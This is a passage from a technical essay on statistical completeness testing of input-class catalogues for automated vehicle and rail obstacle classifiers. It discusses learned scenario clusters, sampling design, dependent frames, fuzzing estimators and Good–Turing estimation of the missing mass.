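When they inspected these clusters by hand, they found only 38 and 67 distinct types, because the program had split some common types across several clusters. The same 346 trips can thus give 2, 38 or 57 classes. No cluster could include cars joining from a slip road, because both drone recordings showed a straight 420-metre stretch without ramps.

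### One dataset and three catalogues

Roßberg and colleagues set the number of clusters in their 2025 study, which lets readers see how the partition affects the test. They cut the highD dataset into three-second scenarios, each with the positions and velocities of a target vehicle and up to eight neighbours. They trained a vector-quantising autoencoder, a pair of neural networks with a bottleneck between them, on 9,841 of these scenarios.

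The first network compresses a scenario into 64 numbers. The program replaces these numbers with the nearest reference point in a codebook, which is a list of reference points in the same format. The second network then rebuilds the scenario from that reference point alone. Training adjusts both networks and the codebook until the rebuilt scenarios resemble the originals. All scenarios with the same reference point form one category.

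Such models tend to leave part of the codebook unused, and an earlier one had used only 49 of its 60 entries. Roßberg and colleagues chose a variant that pulls rarely used reference points towards real scenarios during training. It filled all the entries in codebooks of 64 and 128, and 253 out of 256 in the largest. They then ran the completeness calculation on each catalogue. These are the results for $p_{new}$ = 0.001 and τ = 0.95:

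| Categories in use | Rebuilding error, training scenarios | Rebuilding error, held-out scenarios | Samples needed | Result for 9,841 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.41 | 4.40 | 3,853 | pass |
| 128 | 0.32 | 3.50 | 29,986 | fail |
| 253 | 0.23 | 2.70 | 35,773 | fail |

The same 9,841 scenarios pass the test when sorted into 64 categories and fail when sorted into 128, although the evidence about a missing type has not changed. If a type with a probability of 0.001 were missing from the catalogue, the chance that 9,841 random draws would all avoid it would be about 1 in 19,000. This chance does not depend on how the tester sorted the scenarios drawn.

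The required number of draws jumps because the calculation includes the known categories. A category with a single scenario among 9,841 has an estimated probability of about 0.0001, and seeing it again with 95% probability takes about 29,500 draws. The middle catalogue probably contains one such category, since its reported requirement is 29,986. Seeing two such categories again would take about 36,200 draws, close to the figure for the largest catalogue. The smallest catalogue requires 3,853 draws, so its rarest category probably has about nine scenarios. A tester who leaves the known classes out of the calculation, as the previous section recommended, needs 2,994 draws in all three cases.

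A category with a single scenario is not necessarily a rare event on the road. The training method pulls neglected reference points towards real scenarios, so a point can end up with one scenario that differs little from its neighbours.

Splitting categories further raises the requirement only when it produces some that are about as rare as the hypothetical class, or rarer. Hauer and colleagues found that the number of types hardly matters because every highway type in their experiment was too common to affect the requirement. Their finding is therefore compatible with the later result of Roßberg and colleagues, who write that the two contradict each other.

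They also conclude that developers have a strong incentive to keep the number of categories low, and warn that too few would group dissimilar scenarios together. In their version of the test, the easiest way to pass would be to put all traffic into one category. Leaving the known classes out of the calculation removes part of this incentive, but a coarse catalogue still makes the test easier to pass because fewer inputs count as new.

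### Frequencies that are not those of the road

The 1-in-19,000 figure assumes that the scenarios were drawn at random from real traffic, but Roßberg and colleagues balanced their data. The target vehicle then kept its lane in about a third of the scenarios, changed left in another third and changed right in the rest. Lane changes are much rarer on a real motorway. In the highD counts of de Gelder and colleagues, about 3,000 of the 237,000 scenarios fall into the two categories in which the vehicle under study changes lane, though these categories exclude lane changes with no other vehicle nearby.

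Balancing is reasonable for training, because a network learns little about manoeuvres that are rare in its training data. But $p_{new}$ then refers to probability in the balanced data rather than on the road. If between 1% and 10% of real scenarios are lane changes, a kind of lane-keeping scenario with a probability of 0.001 on the road has a probability of only about 0.00035 in the balanced data. The chance that 9,841 draws miss it is about 3%, several hundred times higher than for an unbalanced sample. By a similar argument, missing kinds of lane change become easier to find.

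The shortened simulation does far less harm, since no result in the table is close to the threshold. Roßberg and colleagues report a standard deviation of 6,179 draws for the largest catalogue. With a permitted error of 0.01 of a draw, the rule then requires about 1.5 trillion rounds, which supports the likely explanation for why the number of rounds was in the trillions.

### A "none of these" outcome

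A more serious fault is that the program could not have classed any scenario as new, because it assigns every scenario to the nearest reference point, however far away. A car driving against the traffic would join one of the existing categories, just as it would have to go into one of the six hand-made city types.

Roßberg and colleagues had set aside 4,217 scenarios for testing. Apart from the balancing, these would have been enough for a proper completeness test at $p_{new}$ = 0.001, which requires 2,994 fresh draws and a catalogue fixed on the training data. But the method could only assign them to known categories. The rebuilding error was more than ten times as large for these scenarios as for the training ones, so many of them must have matched their category poorly. The network may have overfitted the training scenarios, or some of the held-out scenarios may have been of a new kind,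 but the published figures are not enough to tell which.

The effect on the sample size is easy to calculate. Let d be the probability that the tester recognises an input from a missing class as new. The tester is then waiting for an event with probability d$p_{new}$, so the number of draws becomes

$$S = \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-d\,p_{new})}$$

If the tester recognises half of the inputs from a new class as new, the required sample size for $p_{new}$ = 0.001 rises from 2,994 to 5,990. A nearest-category rule assigns every input to an existing category, so d, the fraction recognised as new, is zero and no sample is large enough.

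The catalogue therefore needs a "none of these" outcome, with a written rule for when to use it. For a hand-made list, the rule can be that a scenario belongs to a class only if it meets every point of the class's description. For learned clusters, the tester can borrow from open-set recognition, the study of classifiers that must reject inputs from unknown categories. *SelEx* (2024) reviews methods that reject an input if the model reconstructs it badly, or if it lies far from the typical examples of every known category. A vector-quantising autoencoder already computes both the reconstruction error and the distance, so the tester only has to set a limit and send every scenario beyond it to a person.

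That limit should come from familiar scenarios that the network did not see in training. Judging by the errors in the table, a limit based on the training scenarios would flag a large share of the other familiar ones. Even a well-chosen limit will produce false alarms. If it flags one familiar scenario in 1,000, a sample of 2,994 will contain about three false alarms and has only a 5% chance of containing none. A flag should therefore count as a possible new class until an assessor has compared the scenario with the descriptions in the catalogue.

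To estimate d, the tester can retrain the model without a known class, such as cut-ins, and see what share of cut-ins the rule flags. The class that is actually missing could be among the hardest to recognise, so it makes sense to repeat this with several classes and use the lowest share.

The rule for what counts as an input class has to be set before sampling starts. Otherwise testers can keep the catalogue looking complete by fitting every new input into an existing class, for example by counting a truck losing its load as a slow vehicle ahead.

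### How fine the classes should be

Roßberg and colleagues say their study is limited by the lack of a reliable measure for the best number of categories. Categories in the finer catalogues were more uniform. The average for held-out scenarios fell from 0.56 with 64 categories to 0.35 with 253, on a scale where 0 means that all scenarios in a category lead to the same manoeuvre and 1.585 means an even mixture of the three manoeuvres. But the model did not get better at predicting the manoeuvre. With each of the three catalogues, it was right for between 85% and 90% of the held-out scenarios of each kind. They had expected an improvement and suspect that this test is too imprecise. Another possible explanation is that many of the additional categories differ in ways that do not matter for driving.

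A later experiment shows directly that an irrelevant car can change which cluster a scenario falls into. In *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data*, Roßberg, Hasirlioglu and colleagues (2026) inserted a distant car into 50 motorway scenarios. The car kept its lane and speed and had no influence on the vehicle under study. Only 6.8% of the altered scenarios stayed in the same cluster as the original. (The published percentages fit a total of 44 scenarios, presumably those in the training part of the data.) The researchers then made the network also predict, from the reference point, how the vehicle's behaviour changed and how strongly each neighbour affected it. This raised the share to 56.8%, so the irrelevant car still moved more than four in ten scenarios to a different cluster. A coupon-collector test that treated such clusters as input classes would partly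 be counting differences caused by irrelevant cars.

The same study avoids this by defining scenarios as Bouzouraa and Hasirlioglu proposed in *Scenario as Specification* (2025). A new scenario begins only when the correct behaviour for the automated vehicle changes. Following another car in the same lane remains one scenario even if other cars overtake or the road bends. If a car cuts in and the vehicle has to slow down to restore a safe distance, a new scenario begins.

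Recordings show only what drivers did, so Roßberg and colleagues had to look for changes in observed behaviour. Their rules found 109 of 119 changes marked by hand and raised 38 false alarms. The ten missed changes would never have become scenarios, so no later step could have identified them as new.

For a driving system, the definition requires that situations calling for different responses belong to different classes, which is a sensible minimum. A classifier with only a few labels needs finer classes than that, because different kinds of input can share a label. The freight-train detector, for example, should label cows, cars and fallen trees all as "obstacle".

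The uniformity hypothesis can help the tester choose classes, even when applied by judgement. Cows and trees belong in separate classes because the detector must pick out a different shape, surface and way of moving for each, which is good reason to expect different failure rates. Two breeds of cow usually don't need separate classes, although black cows at night might. Wiesbrock and Großmann discuss *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), in which Peleska, Brüning and colleagues derive the classes from the trained network itself. However the classes are chosen, some inputs in a class will be harder than others, so a complete list of classes does not rule out errors within them.

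An assessor must also be able to recognise a new class, and a label such as "codebook entry 167" doesn't tell them what to look for in a recording. Learned clusters are therefore most useful as suggestions. Hauer and colleagues (2020) recommend that developers derive scenario types both by hand and automatically. A team can go through the clusters, merge those that people cannot tell apart, and describe each remaining type with a few borderline examples. Before sampling starts, two assessors should independently sort the same few hundred recordings. If they often disagree about which recordings fit none of the classes, the descriptions need more work, because the test result would depend on who did the sorting.

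## Collecting a sample that supports the calculation

Counting can begin once the tester has fixed the classes and the rule for recognising a new one. The formula for the number of draws holds only if the draws are independent and all come from the operating distribution. A violation would not show in the result, because 2,994 images from one afternoon count the same as 2,994 from random moments over a year.

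### Flat country and mountains

Hauer and colleagues warn that a tester who keeps collecting data in flat terrain is unlikely to find the scenario types common in mountains. They also rule out data from a single straight 10-kilometre stretch of motorway.

Suppose a car will spend 5% of its time in mountains, but all the recordings come from flat country. Buses that need both lanes to get round a hairpin bend make up 2% of mountain scenarios, and therefore 0.1% of all scenarios. In 2,994 random draws from the whole operating distribution, the tester would have a 95% chance of meeting at least one. In flat country the chance is zero, however many recordings the tester makes. The p in $(1-p)^S$ has to be the class's share of the traffic that the tester actually samples, which here is zero. The recordings can't rule out the possibility that a single missing class makes up the entire 5%.

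Sampling too little in the mountains is less serious, because the tester can compensate by collecting more data. If 1% of the draws come from the mountains instead of 5%, the buses turn up a fifth as often and the tester needs about 15,000 draws.

An assessor can look for gaps in the sample by comparing the recordings with independent figures on use, such as timetables, traffic counts or weather records. If 5% of use is in mountains, about 150 of 2,994 random draws should come from there. Even 100 random draws would have only a 0.6% chance of including none, so a complete absence means that the sampling was not random. This comparison works only for features that have such figures. Sorting the recordings by region and season also helps. If each new region has brought several new classes, the next one probably will too.

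Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that ISO 21448 requires testing as a whole to cover the possible scenarios representatively. They assume that observing traffic from fixed places cannot ensure this, and conclude that the data must come from customers' vehicles. That is a fair objection to the highD drone recordings, which show straight stretches of motorway. But fleet data can have gaps too. Because storage and bandwidth are limited, Reichenbächer and his colleagues want each car to reduce its recordings to a compact description and send that. The description gives every vehicle one sideways and one lengthwise action at any moment. It has no obvious place for an animal such as a kangaroo, so a tester who receives only the description might never learn that one was there.

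### Data collected for another purpose

Developers often have large training datasets, but the images in them may not be valid draws for the test. Someone may have picked the images because they were interesting, or discarded those that annotators could not label. An image that nobody can label may well belong to a missing class, so discarding such images can hide the classes that the test is meant to detect.

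Some cars save a recording only when something unusual happens, such as an emergency reaction or an unexpected takeover by the driver. These recordings are useful for finding new classes but are a poor basis for the count, because a system that mistakes a fallen tree for clear track will not react and so will not save the recording.

Simulated inputs cannot count towards S either, because whoever configures the simulation chooses how often fallen trees appear, and a simulator that doesn't include trees will never produce a fallen one. ISO 21448 lists random variation of scenario parameters as a way to search for unknown scenarios. This can reveal difficult combinations of known elements, which the developer can then add to the catalogue, but it provides no evidence of how often they occur on the road.

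### Sampling each condition separately

If the developer knows how much of the use falls under each condition, the sample does not have to match those shares. The tester can divide the operating distribution into strata, such as flat country and mountains, and draw at random within each. Let $w_h$ be the share of use in stratum h and $n_h$ the number of draws from it. For a missing class with an overall probability of $p_{new}$, the chance that the whole sample misses it is at most

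$$\exp\left(-p_{new}\,\min_h \frac{n_h}{w_h}\right)$$

The calculation uses the minimum because the tester does not know where the missing class occurs. In the worst case, it occurs only in the stratum with the fewest draws relative to its share of use. With 2,850 draws from flat country and 150 from mountains, the ratio of draws to share of use is 3,000 in both strata, and the chance of missing a class with probability 0.001 is just under 5%. With only 50 mountain draws, the ratio there falls to 1,000 and the chance of missing it rises to about 37%. A developer who already has a large random sample from flat country can therefore correct the shortfall by adding 150 random draws from the mountains.

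The formula also applies to balanced data. In the highD scenarios that Roßberg and colleagues balanced, the lane-keeping stratum has the fewest draws relative to its share of real traffic, so it sets the minimum.

The weights have to be right, too. If mountains account for 10% of use instead of 5%, the 150 draws have about a 22% chance of missing a mountain class whose overall probability is 0.001. Rail operators can estimate the weights more easily because timetables show how much of the running falls on each line. Draws within a stratum must also be random. If all 150 came from one mountain pass, the original problem would recur within the stratum.

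### Counting drives instead of frames

A camera on a moving train or car takes many pictures of the same thing. Suppose a tester has 50,000 video frames from 100 independent drives, and the missing class persists for a whole drive, such as images taken through a frozen lens. If the lens is frozen on a share p of drives, the probability that none of the 100 drives includes the class is $(1-p)^{100}$. This falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so 3% is the 95% upper limit on the share of drives with such a class if it has never appeared in the sample.

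A tester who counted every frame as a draw would get a limit of 0.006%, about 500 times lower. That would seem to rule out a lens that freezes on 1% of drives, but there is a 37% chance that 100 drives would include no such freeze.

Encounters with most classes are shorter than a drive. If an average encounter fills L frames, and a class makes up a share p of all frames, then n frames contain about np/L separate encounters with it. The chance of having none is roughly $e^{-np/L}$. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent draws that would provide the same evidence, is therefore about n/L. For an obstacle that stays in view for 50 frames, the 50,000 frames are equivalent to about 1,000 draws, and the limit is 0.3%. L is unknown for an unseen class, so the cautious choice is the longest plausible duration.

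A single independent draw may span more than one drive. If the 100 drives took place on ten days, and the missing class is a kind of weather that lasts all day, the tester has ten draws and the limit is 26%. An assessor can check for this by comparing pairs of frames. If two frames from the same drive share a class much more often than two frames from different drives, the frames are not independent. The assessor can then compare drives on the same day with drives on different days to check whether the drives are independent.

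The simplest fix is to use one random frame from each drive. When drives differ in length, this gives too much weight to short drives. Choosing random moments from the whole operating period avoids that, provided few of them fall in the same drive.

Sampling one frame per drive is wasteful, however, if the missing class appears only briefly. The tester can instead treat the whole drive as one draw and list every class that appears in it. If a class makes up 0.1% of frames and each encounter with it lasts 50 frames, it appears in about 1% of 500-frame drives. The tester then needs 299 drives for a 95% chance of seeing it, compared with 2,994 when sampling one frame from each drive.

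Resampling by drive shows how uncertain the estimated frequencies are for classes that appear in the sample. A program picks 100 drives at random from the 100 collected, allowing repeats, and keeps all the frames of each. It recalculates the frequencies and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If it rained throughout 5 of the 100 drives, the estimated share of rainy frames is 5%, with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Resampling individual frames would give a standard error of only 0.1 percentage points. Neither method can put a limit on the frequency of a missing class, because a resample never contains a class that was absent from every drive.

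### Repetition and the Good–Turing estimate

Repeated frames also distort the Good–Turing estimate, which is the usual estimate of the missing mass (the total probability of all classes absent from the sample). It is the number of classes that occur exactly once divided by the number of draws. If each of the 100 drives had its own kind of weather, there would be 100 classes with 500 frames each. The estimate would be zero because no class would occur in exactly one frame, but it would be 100% if each drive counted as one draw.

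Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, analyse a less extreme example in which each observation repeats the previous one with probability 1 − p and is otherwise a fresh draw from a very large number of equally likely classes. A class seen only once must come from a fresh draw, so the expected Good–Turing estimate is at most about p. If a fresh draw occurs every 500 frames on average, this limit is 0.2%, while the true missing mass can be above 75%. A longer recording does not fix the error if there are still many more classes than frames.

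Their fix is to ignore a window of neighbouring frames around each frame. The estimate is the share of frames whose class occurs nowhere outside their window. A window that covers only the frame itself gives the ordinary Good–Turing estimate. The window must be longer than the mixing time, which is roughly the number of frames after which the starting class no longer helps to predict the current one. The method suits a camera that runs for weeks without a natural break. If the frames come from separate drives, the tester can leave out each frame's own drive instead.

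The repair removes the bias, but the frames still carry less information than 50,000 independent draws would. Pananjady and colleagues show that the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to the mixing time divided by the number of frames, apart from a logarithmic factor. They cite an earlier result showing that no estimator can do much better in the worst case. Their guarantee assumes that the tester chooses the window without looking at the data.

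### When earlier finds guide the search

A different kind of dependence arises in fuzzing, a software testing method that runs a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to find errors. The pieces of code that an input reaches correspond to input classes. A blackbox fuzzer keeps altering the same starting files, so its inputs are close to independent draws. A greybox fuzzer also alters any earlier input that reached new code, so its later inputs depend on its earlier ones.

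Böhme's framework *STADS* (2018) applied estimators from ecology to fuzzing, and a preliminary study found that they performed well even for a greybox fuzzer. However, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk that a greybox fuzzer would still find an error. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches the permitted level might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the actual risk down to that level.

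The cause is adaptive bias. Liyanage (2021) explains in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* that each file added to the collection changes the distribution of later inputs, and the probability of reaching a particular error rises during the campaign. Counts from the whole campaign therefore include a long early period when that probability was lower. The 2021 work proposed two kinds of correction. A reset estimator uses only the data collected since a recent file was added. A mean local estimator keeps separate counts for each file in the collection and averages the results. In experiments with the fuzzer LibFuzzer, the mean local Good–Turing estimate was almost never too low.

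Data collection for a classifier becomes adaptive when a team finds a fallen tree and sends its recording cars into forests, or programs a fleet to upload images that resemble earlier failures. The bias may differ in direction from the bias in fuzzing, because a fuzzer's estimate concerns the next input the fuzzer will generate, whereas a railway's operating distribution does not depend on where the team searches. Searching forests makes the estimate too high if the team keeps finding rare kinds of tree, and too low if the team neglects bridges and tunnels where other unseen classes occur.

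*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reduces adaptive bias by shuffling the inputs within short stretches of a campaign, so that each stretch resembles a blackbox campaign. For four of five programs, its predictions of how quickly a fuzzer would reach new code had errors at least ten times smaller than those of an existing method. Shuffling would not help with the 50,000 frames, because it doesn't change how many times each class occurs.

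A separate random sample is a more dependable fix for a classifier. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to measure adaptive bias by running guided and unguided campaigns from the same starting files. Developers can do something similar by reserving part of the recording time for moments chosen at random in advance. They can search wherever they like during the rest and add what they find to the catalogue, but only the recordings from the random moments count towards S.

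### Several new classes in one draw

If a whole drive counts as one draw, a draw can contain several classes. One drive in a snowstorm might include a buried track, a broken branch and a stranded car, none of which appears on any other drive. If these are the only singletons in 100 drives, the Good–Turing estimate is 3%, which means 0.03 new classes are expected per drive. The probability that the next drive contains anything new is probably nearer 1%, because all three singletons appeared on the same drive.

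*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2026) examines the same problem in fuzzing, where one input can reach thousands of pieces of code. In the paper's example, the hundredth input enters a rarely used part of a program and raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021. The Good–Turing estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme correct this by counting the inputs that contain at least one singleton. That number rises only from 2 to 3, so the corrected estimate is 0.03. The method comes from *Generalized Sample Coverage with an Application to Chinese Poems* (Ma and Chao, 1993), which developed it for observations that can contain several dependent classes.

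Lee and Böhme tested the correction on eight programs, running 20 blackbox campaigns of 24 hours on each. To find the true probability of reaching new code, they continued each campaign and counted how many later inputs did. The corrected estimate had a smaller average error for every program, with a median of about one-fifth of the Good–Turing error. The error fell by 98% for the database program SQLite but by only 5% for the image library libpng, because fewer of libpng's singletons occurred together.

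The difference matters when testers use the estimate to decide how long to test. In SQLite, the true probability of reaching new code fell to 0.001 after about 6 minutes. The corrected estimate reached that level after 7 minutes and the Good–Turing estimate after almost 6 hours.

The correction did less well at predicting actual errors, since most new code contains none. In four programs with known errors, it reduced the relative error of the risk estimate by a factor of 3 to 20, though the paper describes this as one to two orders of magnitude. The corrected estimate was still off by at least 38 times the true risk.

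Lee and Böhme also applied the correction to the mean local estimator for greybox fuzzing. It helped most for four of the eight programs, but the average estimate was still more than ten times too high. The reset estimator was at least 100 times too low for all eight, and underestimating is the more dangerous mistake in safety work.

For recordings from vehicles, the corrected estimate is the number of drives with at least one singleton, divided by the number of drives. It allows for classes that occur together within a drive, but the drives must still be independent. If the snow lasted three days and the same branch lay beside the track throughout, the branch would no longer be a singleton, and the estimate would again be too low.

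### What to record before opening the data

Many of these choices can change the result, so the tester should write them down and date them before anyone looks at the recordings. The entry for the source should name the vehicles, routes and dates, explain how the tester will choose the moments to record, and give the share of use in each stratum and where that figure comes from.

The sampling unit has to match the unit of $p_{new}$, whether that is a drive, a day or a separate encounter with an obstacle. A threshold of one obstacle in 830,000, for example, requires a count of separate obstacles rather than drives or frames. The entry should also give the reason for treating two units as independent, such as a minimum time between them.

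Testers need a written rule for excluding drives and a count of those excluded. If the camera fails in severe frost and the tester discards those drives, the sample contains no information about severe frost. If 1% of drives are missing for such a reason, they could all belong to one class, which the tester would never see however many other drives were collected. Replacing a discarded drive with one from a warmer day restores the planned sample size but adds no information about severe frost.

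The stopping rule states how many units the tester will collect in each stratum and what happens if a new class appears. It should not let the tester stop early just because no new class has appeared. After 59 drives without a new class, the 95% limit for a class that lasts a whole drive is about 5%, and the tester needs all 100 drives to reach the planned 3%.

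## Estimating the total probability of unseen classes

Even a random sample can pass the test for one missing class while hundreds of rarer classes are still missing. Suppose 99% of the obstacles that trains meet belong to common classes, and 1,000 rare classes share the last 1% equally, each with a probability of 0.00001. A tester builds the catalogue from 50,000 independent draws. Each rare class appears 0.5 times on average, so it has a chance of $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%, of staying unseen. The sample will contain about 393 of the rare classes, about 303 of them exactly once. The 607 or so unseen classes together make up about 0.61% of all obstacles.

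With $p_{new}$ = 0.0001 and τ = 0.99, the closed-form calculation requires about 46,050 draws, so the sample is large enough. This result is correct, because no class with a probability of 0.0001 or more is missing. But the combined probability of the missing classes is 60 times $p_{new}$. If a train meets two obstacles a day and its detector gets every unseen kind wrong, it will report a clear track in front of an obstacle about once every 82 days. Gleirscher and colleagues consider a rate of once in more than 1,100 years tolerable.

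A collision is equally bad whether the obstacle belongs to one large missing class or to one of 607 tiny ones. The calculation that turned a tolerable rate of harm into a value of $p_{new}$ therefore gives a limit on the missing mass, not just on the probability of a single class.

The full test of Hauer and colleagues fails on this sample. It would have failed with only one singleton (a class that occurs exactly once), so the failure doesn't indicate how much is missing, but the number of singletons does.

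### Leaving one draw out

The missing mass is the probability that a new draw belongs to an unseen class. We can estimate it by the share of the 50,000 draws whose class occurs only once in the sample. Each of these draws would have revealed a new class had it come last, and because the draws are independent, any draw was equally likely to come last.

A draw passes the check exactly when its class is a singleton. With $f_1$ for the number of singletons and n for the number of draws, the estimate is

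$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{303}{50{,}000} = 0.61\%$$

This is the Good–Turing estimate, and here it agrees with the true value. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) derives it the same way and contrasts it with the plug-in estimate, which treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and therefore always gives a missing mass of zero.

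Alan Turing developed the method during the Second World War while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. McAllester and Schapire (2000), in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, retell the account of I. J. Good, who worked with Turing. Part of the Enigma key was a three-letter sequence that operators picked from a book listing all such sequences in random order. The book tended to fall open at the same pages, so operators often picked an entry that someone had already used. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current, unknown entry had been used before, given a sample of earlier ones. Good published the analysis in 1953 with Turing's permission.

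Böhme's STADS framework brought the method to software testing, where it also helps to estimate the risk of errors. If no test has triggered an error so far, any input that triggers one will produce behavior not seen before. The estimated probability of new behavior is therefore a rough upper limit on the probability that the next input triggers an error. This limit does not carry over directly to a classifier, which can also make errors on classes it has seen many times.

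### The size of the error

The estimate is slightly too high on average, because leaving out one draw makes the sample smaller. Its expected value is the sum of $p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}$ over all classes, whereas the expected missing mass is the sum of $p_j(1-p_j)^n$. As McAllester and Schapire show, the difference is at most 1/n, which is 0.002 percentage points for 50,000 draws. In the example, the difference is several hundred times smaller than that.

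Chance matters much more than bias. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, gives a formula for the mean squared error. Ignoring terms of order 1/n², it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{2E[f_2]}{n} + \frac{E[f_1]}{n}\left(1 - \frac{E[f_1]}{n}\right)\right]$$

where $f_2$ is the number of classes that occur exactly twice. The example has about 76 of these, which gives a typical error of 0.04 percentage points. An engineer could reasonably report a missing mass of 0.61%, give or take about 0.1.

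This range is not a guarantee, since it relies on the observed counts being close to their expected values. Some published bounds hold for every possible distribution. McAllester and Schapire prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$M \le \frac{f_1}{n} + \left(2\sqrt{2}+\sqrt{3}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{n}}$$

For 303 singletons in 50,000 draws and δ = 0.05, the bound is 4.7%. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, prove a tighter bound, which gives 2.9%. They add up three errors: the bias of the estimate, its chance variation around its average, and the chance variation of the missing mass. For the estimate's chance variation, they note that changing one draw can change the number of singletons by at most two.

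Both bounds are well above the estimate because they must hold for the least favourable distribution and their proofs are loose. Skorski shows that the estimator's worst-case mean squared error is about 0.608/n, which means a typical error of 0.35 percentage points for 50,000 draws. No other method could reduce this worst-case error very much. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that every estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of at least about 0.25/n, which means a typical error of 0.22 percentage points for the same number of draws.

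An error of 0.04 percentage points is small compared with 0.61%, but it is about 300 times the freight train's limit of 0.00012%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof by Mossel and Ohannessian that no estimator of the missing mass is reliable in relative terms for all distributions. The Good–Turing estimate also moves in steps of 1/n. With 50,000 draws, its smallest value above zero is 0.002%, about 17 times the freight train's limit. A sample without singletons gives an estimate of zero, but that doesn't show the limit has been met.

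### Newer estimators

Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, show that the expected missing mass depends almost entirely on how many classes occur once, twice, three times and so on:

$$E[M] = \frac{E[f_1]}{n} - \frac{E[f_2]}{\binom{n}{2}} + \frac{E[f_3]}{\binom{n}{3}} - \dots$$

The series' remainder shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. The first term is the Good–Turing estimate, and using the observed counts in every term gives an estimator with almost no bias. This helps little because the typical error in estimating the missing mass stays about the same. In the example, the second term is only about 0.000006 percentage points.

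They therefore wrote a program that rearranges the series in many ways and searches for the version with the smallest estimated error on the given sample. They tested it on six distributions over 200 classes. The mean squared error averaged 74% of Good–Turing's with 100 draws, 77% with 200 and 84% with 400, though it was slightly higher than Good–Turing's for the most skewed distribution with 100 draws. An estimator found for one distribution could also do badly on another. A 20% reduction in mean squared error makes the typical error only about 10% smaller, which would reduce the error in the tester's example from 0.043 to about 0.038 percentage points. That improvement hardly justifies replacing a formula that anyone can check by hand in a safety assessment.

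The number of classes that occur twice, $f_2$, also helps in deciding whether to continue sampling. The next draw lowers the missing mass by about $2f_2/n^2$ on average. With 76 classes that occur twice, 10,000 more draws would lower it by only about 0.06 percentage points. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate of this rate to decide when to stop requesting answers from a language model.

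Feldman and colleagues bound the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate by 3.5/n. This bound is weaker than Skorski's result, but their proof covers any event that rarely changes when one draw is left out. For instance, a tester can estimate the probability that the next obstacle appears in a storm and belongs to an unseen class. The estimate is the number of classes seen exactly once, in a storm, divided by n, the total number of draws.

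The tester has to choose the condition before looking at the sample. Otherwise, the tester could easily find a condition without singletons and declare the catalogue complete there. Feldman and colleagues give an extreme example in which the selected region consists of the singletons themselves. It contains no unseen class, so its missing mass is zero, but the estimate is about 37%. Choosing from a short list written in advance is much safer, because their bound on the mean squared error grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

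### Unseen classes that the classifier gets wrong

A classifier may handle some unseen classes correctly, such as a fallen birch after training on fallen oaks. The leave-one-out argument can account for this if the developers trained the classifier on other data. They run it on the 303 singletons and count the errors. If it misses 30, they estimate a probability of 30/50,000, or 0.06%, that the next obstacle is of an unseen class and the classifier misses it. If the developers trained it on the same 50,000 draws, the error count could be far too low, because the classifier may have memorised the singletons.

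For arbitrary facts, a model that has not seen the answer can only guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extend an earlier result from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model (one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training) to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the error rate, which is the share of facts that appear only once minus three correction terms. The first is small when there are many possible wrong answers, as with birthdays. The second shrinks with the number of training examples, though it is still about 12 percentage points for a million. The third measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the frequencies in its training data. Such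 errors are not inevitable for every language model, because a model can answer that it does not know.

### A fixed catalogue and a fresh sample

To get a guarantee close to the estimate, the tester can fix the catalogue and then draw a fresh sample. Each new draw either belongs to a class in the catalogue or gets the outcome "none of these". The probability of "none of these" is the missing mass M of the catalogue, however many classes it is made up of. The chance that n independent draws all fall inside the catalogue is $(1-M)^n$. If no new class appears, the limit at confidence τ is

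$$M \le 1-(1-\tau)^{1/n}$$

which is very nearly 3/n at 95%. For 50,000 draws, the total missing mass is at most 0.006%. If it were any larger, a sample of this size would have revealed a new class at least 95% of the time.

The formula is the same as for one hypothetical class, but $p_{new}$ now stands for all the missing classes together. A tester who fixes the catalogue first therefore gets a much stronger result from the same number of draws. A fresh sample also avoids most of the extra draws otherwise needed for a guarantee that holds for every distribution. The tester would need about 25.5 million draws to bring the margin in the bound of Bubeck and colleagues down to 0.1 percentage points, whereas a fresh sample of 2,994 draws without a new class limits the missing mass to 0.1%.

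The catalogue in the example would fail. It lacks classes that make up 0.61% of obstacles, so the first new one would appear after about 165 fresh draws on average. If the tester continued to 50,000 draws, about 303 would fall outside the original catalogue. Even with this failure, the usual binomial calculation would give an upper bound of 0.67% on the missing mass with 95% confidence, down from a comparable bound of 2.9% from the first sample alone.

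### Why the two designs must not be mixed

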